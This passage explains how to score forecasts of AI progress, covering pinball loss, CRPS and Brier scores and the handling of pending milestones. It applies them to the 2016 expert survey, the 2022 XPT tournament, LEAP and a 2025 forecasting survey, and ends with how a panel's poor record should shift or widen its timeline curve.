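Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, makes this trick expensive. If a forecaster gave date *q* for probability *p* and the milestone arrived at time *y*, the loss is

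*p* × (*y* − *q*) if it arrived after *q*, and (1 − *p*) × (*q* − *y*) if it arrived before.

For a 90% date, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the milestone comes after the date and 0.1 for each year it comes before. Moving the date one year later therefore adds 0.1 to the penalty if the milestone comes first and reduces it by 0.9 if it doesn't. The expected increase and reduction are equal when the chance that the milestone comes first is 90%, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by giving the date they believe has a 90% chance of being late enough.

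Suppose one researcher gives 5, 20 and 50 years as the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, and another gives 15, 20 and 25. If the milestone arrives in year 30, the first researcher's losses are 0.1 × 25, 0.5 × 10 and 0.1 × 20, which add up to 9.5. The second researcher's are 0.1 × 15, 0.5 × 10 and 0.9 × 5, which add up to 11.

| Milestone arrives in | Loss for 5, 20 and 50 years | Loss for 15, 20 and 25 years |
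|---|---|---|
| Year 22 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Year 30 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Year 60 | 34.5 | 56.0 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to the whole curve:

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*t*) − 1(*t* ≥ *y*)]² d*t*,

where 1(*t* ≥ *y*) is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. It equals twice the average pinball loss over all probabilities from 0 to 100%. For someone who names a single date with certainty, it is simply the error in years. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the next 40 years scores 5.8 if the milestone arrives in year 10, about the same as someone who was certain of year 16.

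If a forecaster gives a 20% probability to "never" and the milestone does arrive, the CRPS is infinite because the forecaster's cumulative probability curve stays 20 points short of 100% for ever. Organisers can avoid this by stopping the calculation at a fixed year, such as 2100.

At any one date, the quantity inside the integral is a Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome. For "by year X" questions, analysts average this score over many events. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

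### Milestones that have not arrived

These formulas need an arrival date, which future milestones don't yet have, but leaving those milestones out biases the results. Suppose a perfectly calibrated researcher forecasts 100 similar milestones, using the Weibull curve with a median of about 20 years. After 10 years, about 23 of them have arrived, all well before their median dates. An analyst who scores only those 23 will wrongly conclude that the researcher forecast dates that were far too late.

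To avoid this, analysts can score every milestone up to the present. A "by 2026" question has an answer whether or not the milestone arrived. An analyst can also compute the CRPS only up to today's date, so that a milestone still pending after 10 years adds the integral of *F*(*t*)² over those years. This is 5 for someone who was certain of year 5, but only 0.16 for the researcher with the Weibull. Someone who said "never" gets zero, the best possible score. Very late forecasts therefore score very well until milestones start to arrive, and early rankings of forecasters mean little. The logarithmic score treats pending milestones similarly, using −ln *f*(*y*) for a milestone that arrived after *y* years and −ln(1 − *F*(*s*)) for one still pending after *s* years.

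### The 2016 survey's nearer milestones

In a post for AI Impacts, Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 ESPAI's median forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at poker. The survey had asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore allowed an extra year and, in February 2023, scored the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. Only publicly disclosed achievements counted.

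| Experts' median probability | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, and the experts had expected about 9. Eight tasks had median dates that had already passed, and AI had achieved four of them, which is the half we would expect if the medians were right. The other six achieved tasks had median dates still several years away, so looking only at the successes would make the experts' dates seem too late.

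The Brier score was 0.21. To calculate it, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability, so a task with a 10% date in year 5 and a 50% date in year 10 counted as 10% between those years. He thought this treated the experts unfairly, but drawing straight lines between the stated points gives almost the same score, 0.22.

The experts' score of 0.22 isn't much better than knowing nothing about the individual tasks, since giving every task their average probability, about 29%, would also have scored 0.22. The experts did know something about which tasks were easier, because randomly reassigning their forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score: 0.31 in Levermore's single trial, and 0.27 on average over all possible reassignments. He also found that the score would have worsened to 0.27 if the experts had expected every task to take 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 if they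 had expected every task to come 1.5 times sooner.

Those comparisons depend on a few disputable judgments. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15. A few months after ChatGPT's release, he counted getting high marks for a high-school essay as not achieved. Changing that judgment would raise the score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Levermore did not score the fixed-year form, whose first deadline was ten years after the survey. An analyst could have done so in 2023 by assuming the same chance of arrival every year, but this would have scored a forecast the experts did not make. For a machine-written top-forty song, the typical expert who answered the fixed-probability form gave 10% within 5 years and 50% within 10. A constant yearly chance that gives 50% within 10 years gives 29% within 5.

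The ten-year deadlines arrived in 2026, so the assumption is no longer needed. On the fixed-probability form, 28 of the 32 median dates fall within ten years, compared with the 8 that Levermore could use. Results on the same tasks could also show which form of question is more accurate. For the top-forty song, the fixed-year form gave a 27.5% chance by the tenth year, while the fixed-probability form gave 50%.

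### The 2022 tournament

The XPT had firmer outcomes, since most of its resolved questions concerned published measurements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects from AI benchmarks to bioweapons. Four of the outcomes concerned AI:

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
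|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. The olympiad question deserves less weight than the others because it asked for the year AI would succeed, so it is in the table only because AI succeeded early. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would still be open.

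Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

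Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group median was more accurate than individuals by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, found something similar in his own AI predictions, which had a Brier score of 0.22. They were most accurate where he could extrapolate numbers and less accurate where he had relied on a few bullish experts.

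### Early results from LEAP

In LEAP's fourth wave (November and December 2025), the median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of 2025. The question counts the best score on any problem set, so it must resolve at 33% or higher, which means AI has already reached the median forecast for 2030.

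A reader pointed out in a comment below the post that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the previous four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two. With so few problems, luck matters. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%. The forecasters should have allowed for a rule that picks the best score, and so should anyone who reads the result as a measure of ability.

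The eighth wave used METR's 80% time horizon to measure software task length. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. The model that reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May had already passed the public's forecast and was within 20 minutes of the experts'.

On METR's chart, time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, the 1.5 hours at the start of the survey would grow to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts' median implies a slower doubling time of about seven months. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.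 A doubling time measured partly on progress below 30 minutes may be too short for horizons above it.

METR has also changed the measure while the forecasts are running. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. LEAP's organisers will need to state which version settles their question, since forecasters had seen only the old one.

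Both LEAP questions are about the highest score achieved by a deadline. A new result can reveal that a forecast was too low before the deadline, but forecasts that were too high can't be identified until the deadline passes. Early reports from panels like LEAP will therefore contain mostly underestimates, even if the forecasts have no bias.

### Which way the misses go

A survey whose questions all closed at the end of 2025 avoids that problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, whom the AI Digest had recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, with the outcomes:

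| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
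| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Half of these forecasters predicted high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they expected faster progress than most. They were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four categories. OpenAI raised three of them, for which the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast could not be scored.

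The revenue forecast shows how a survey's organisers can cause an error that forecasters share. The survey gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. From the correct starting figure, that growth would have given about $22 billion and closed about half of the gap between the forecast and the actual result, in ratio terms. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew by a factor of nearly 5, which almost nobody expected.

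In the XPT, experts and superforecasters missed in the same direction on both AI and climate. They underestimated AI progress, as forecasters did in other contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores as too low both in 2021 and in a 2023 contest. Experts were further off than the other forecasters in the 2023 contest, although they were closer in the XPT. The paper concludes that experts have persistently underestimated AI, but this is too broad for the 2016 survey. Levermore found that progress was faster than those experts expected in text generation and coding but slower in robotics and game playing.

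When groups with different training make the same mistake, they probably all missed or all believed the same thing. Adding superforecasters to a panel of AI researchers would have lowered the XPT's benchmark forecasts further instead of correcting them. Adding members of the public would not clearly help either. In the XPT, educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, and in LEAP the public's forecast of the METR horizon was the lowest of the three groups. But the errors change direction between subjects, so moving every AI date earlier by the same factor would be the wrong correction for robotics.

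Pooling also can't supply knowledge that the members lack. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), natural language processing researchers judged which of two research ideas would work better in experiments. Majority votes by groups of five were right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, about the same as chance. With so few pairs, the true rate could be 10 points higher, but there is no sign of the gain that voting brings when each voter knows a little.

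### Many questions about one fast year

The four AI outcomes in the XPT are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four independent outcomes would be, because better language models improve scores on all four tests together. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of all four would be the product of the separate probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. The evidence would then favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If a single surprise caused all four, the superforecasters might have given that surprise a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, a ratio of less than 4 to 1.

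The formula for the effective number of experts also applies to questions. Suppose fifty AI questions resolve in the same year, and half of the variance in each result comes from how fast the whole field moves that year. Together they count as about two independent questions. In about 6% of years, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see at least 40% of the results come out above their 90% points, though the long-run share is 10%. With independent questions, this would practically never happen.

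A common cause of this kind may have affected forecasts for 2026. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in development, though Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public report. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Anyone who forecast ten benchmarks for 2026 without foreseeing the acceleration would probably have been too low on most of them because of that one mistake.

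More questions about the same year add little. Organisers learn more from questions that resolve in different years, and from questions on subjects such as chip supply, robot sales and the hiring of junior staff, which respond to different causes.

### From benchmarks to dates decades away

Forecasts for 2060 can't be checked for decades, so the short record is the only evidence available of a panel's accuracy. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

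There is some reason to think that accuracy on short-range forecasts carries over to long-range ones. If someone's 80% intervals for next year contain the outcome only half the time, that record gives no reason to trust their intervals for 2060. Levermore cites evidence that forecasting skill generalises across topics, but he found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well at short range also do so at long range. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the pooled probabilities implied, though there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

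A horizon of years is still far short of decades, and even the best forecasters become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. The study demonstrated this large advantage only within a single year.

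More direct tests have found no connection between people's short-run and long-run forecasts. In the XPT, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast the 2025 questions about equally well. The 2019 survey found no significant correlation between dates for nearer milestones and dates for human-level AI.

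Forecasters can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmark scores track progress towards HLMI. If the scores came out as both expected, neither would have reason to change his date.

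Recent evidence on that disputed link is mixed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But in the AI Digest survey, revenue exceeded the forecasts by more than any benchmark did. Customers' willingness to pay shows that AI is useful for some work, but not that it can take over whole occupations.

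Short-range results are a reasonable test of whether a panel's ranges are too narrow and of the first few years of its curve, but they are little help in judging the middle of the curve. Two panels can agree on everything due by 2030 while one gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2045 and the other by 2090. No benchmark result before 2030 will show which panel is more accurate about HLMI.

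### How a poor record should change a curve

An organiser can decide whether to shift or widen a panel's curve by finding the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. If the panel put 85% of its probability on values below the actual one, the outcome is at the 85th percentile. For a calibrated panel, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch at both ends, the ranges were too narrow and the curve should be widened. If they bunch at one end, the forecasts were biased and the curve should be shifted.

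Suppose a panel's 80% intervals have contained only 60% of outcomes, with misses split equally between the two sides. If errors in log time follow a normal distribution, each side of the interval should be about 1.52 times as long in log time. A forecast with 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 5, 20 and 50 years would then become roughly 2.4, 20 and 81 years, and the chance of arrival within five years would rise from 10% to 20%.

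Shifting forecasts to correct for bias needs more caution, since one unusual year can make an unbiased panel look biased. Suppose 30 milestones that resolved in the same year arrived in about 67% of the expected time on average, a mean error of −0.4 in log time, and the individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.6. Before seeing these results, the organiser thought the panel's bias was probably small, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around zero. If the 30 results were independent, the organiser should correct for 88% of the apparent bias, which moves a median of 20 years to about 14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 results provide only as much information as about two independent ones, and the organiser should correct for 33% of the bias, which moves the median to about 17.5 years.

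Even that assumes an error in forecasting benchmarks applies in full to a milestone decades away. An organiser who thinks half of the error carries over would move the median to 18.7 years.

The panellists may also have made the correction themselves. LEAP's members gave their AGI dates in April and May 2026, months after GPT-5.2 had passed their forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro. Some will have seen that result and moved their dates earlier in response, so an organiser who also shifts the pooled curve for that miss would count it twice. Asking panellists whether and when they looked at their past scores would show how much of the correction is still needed.
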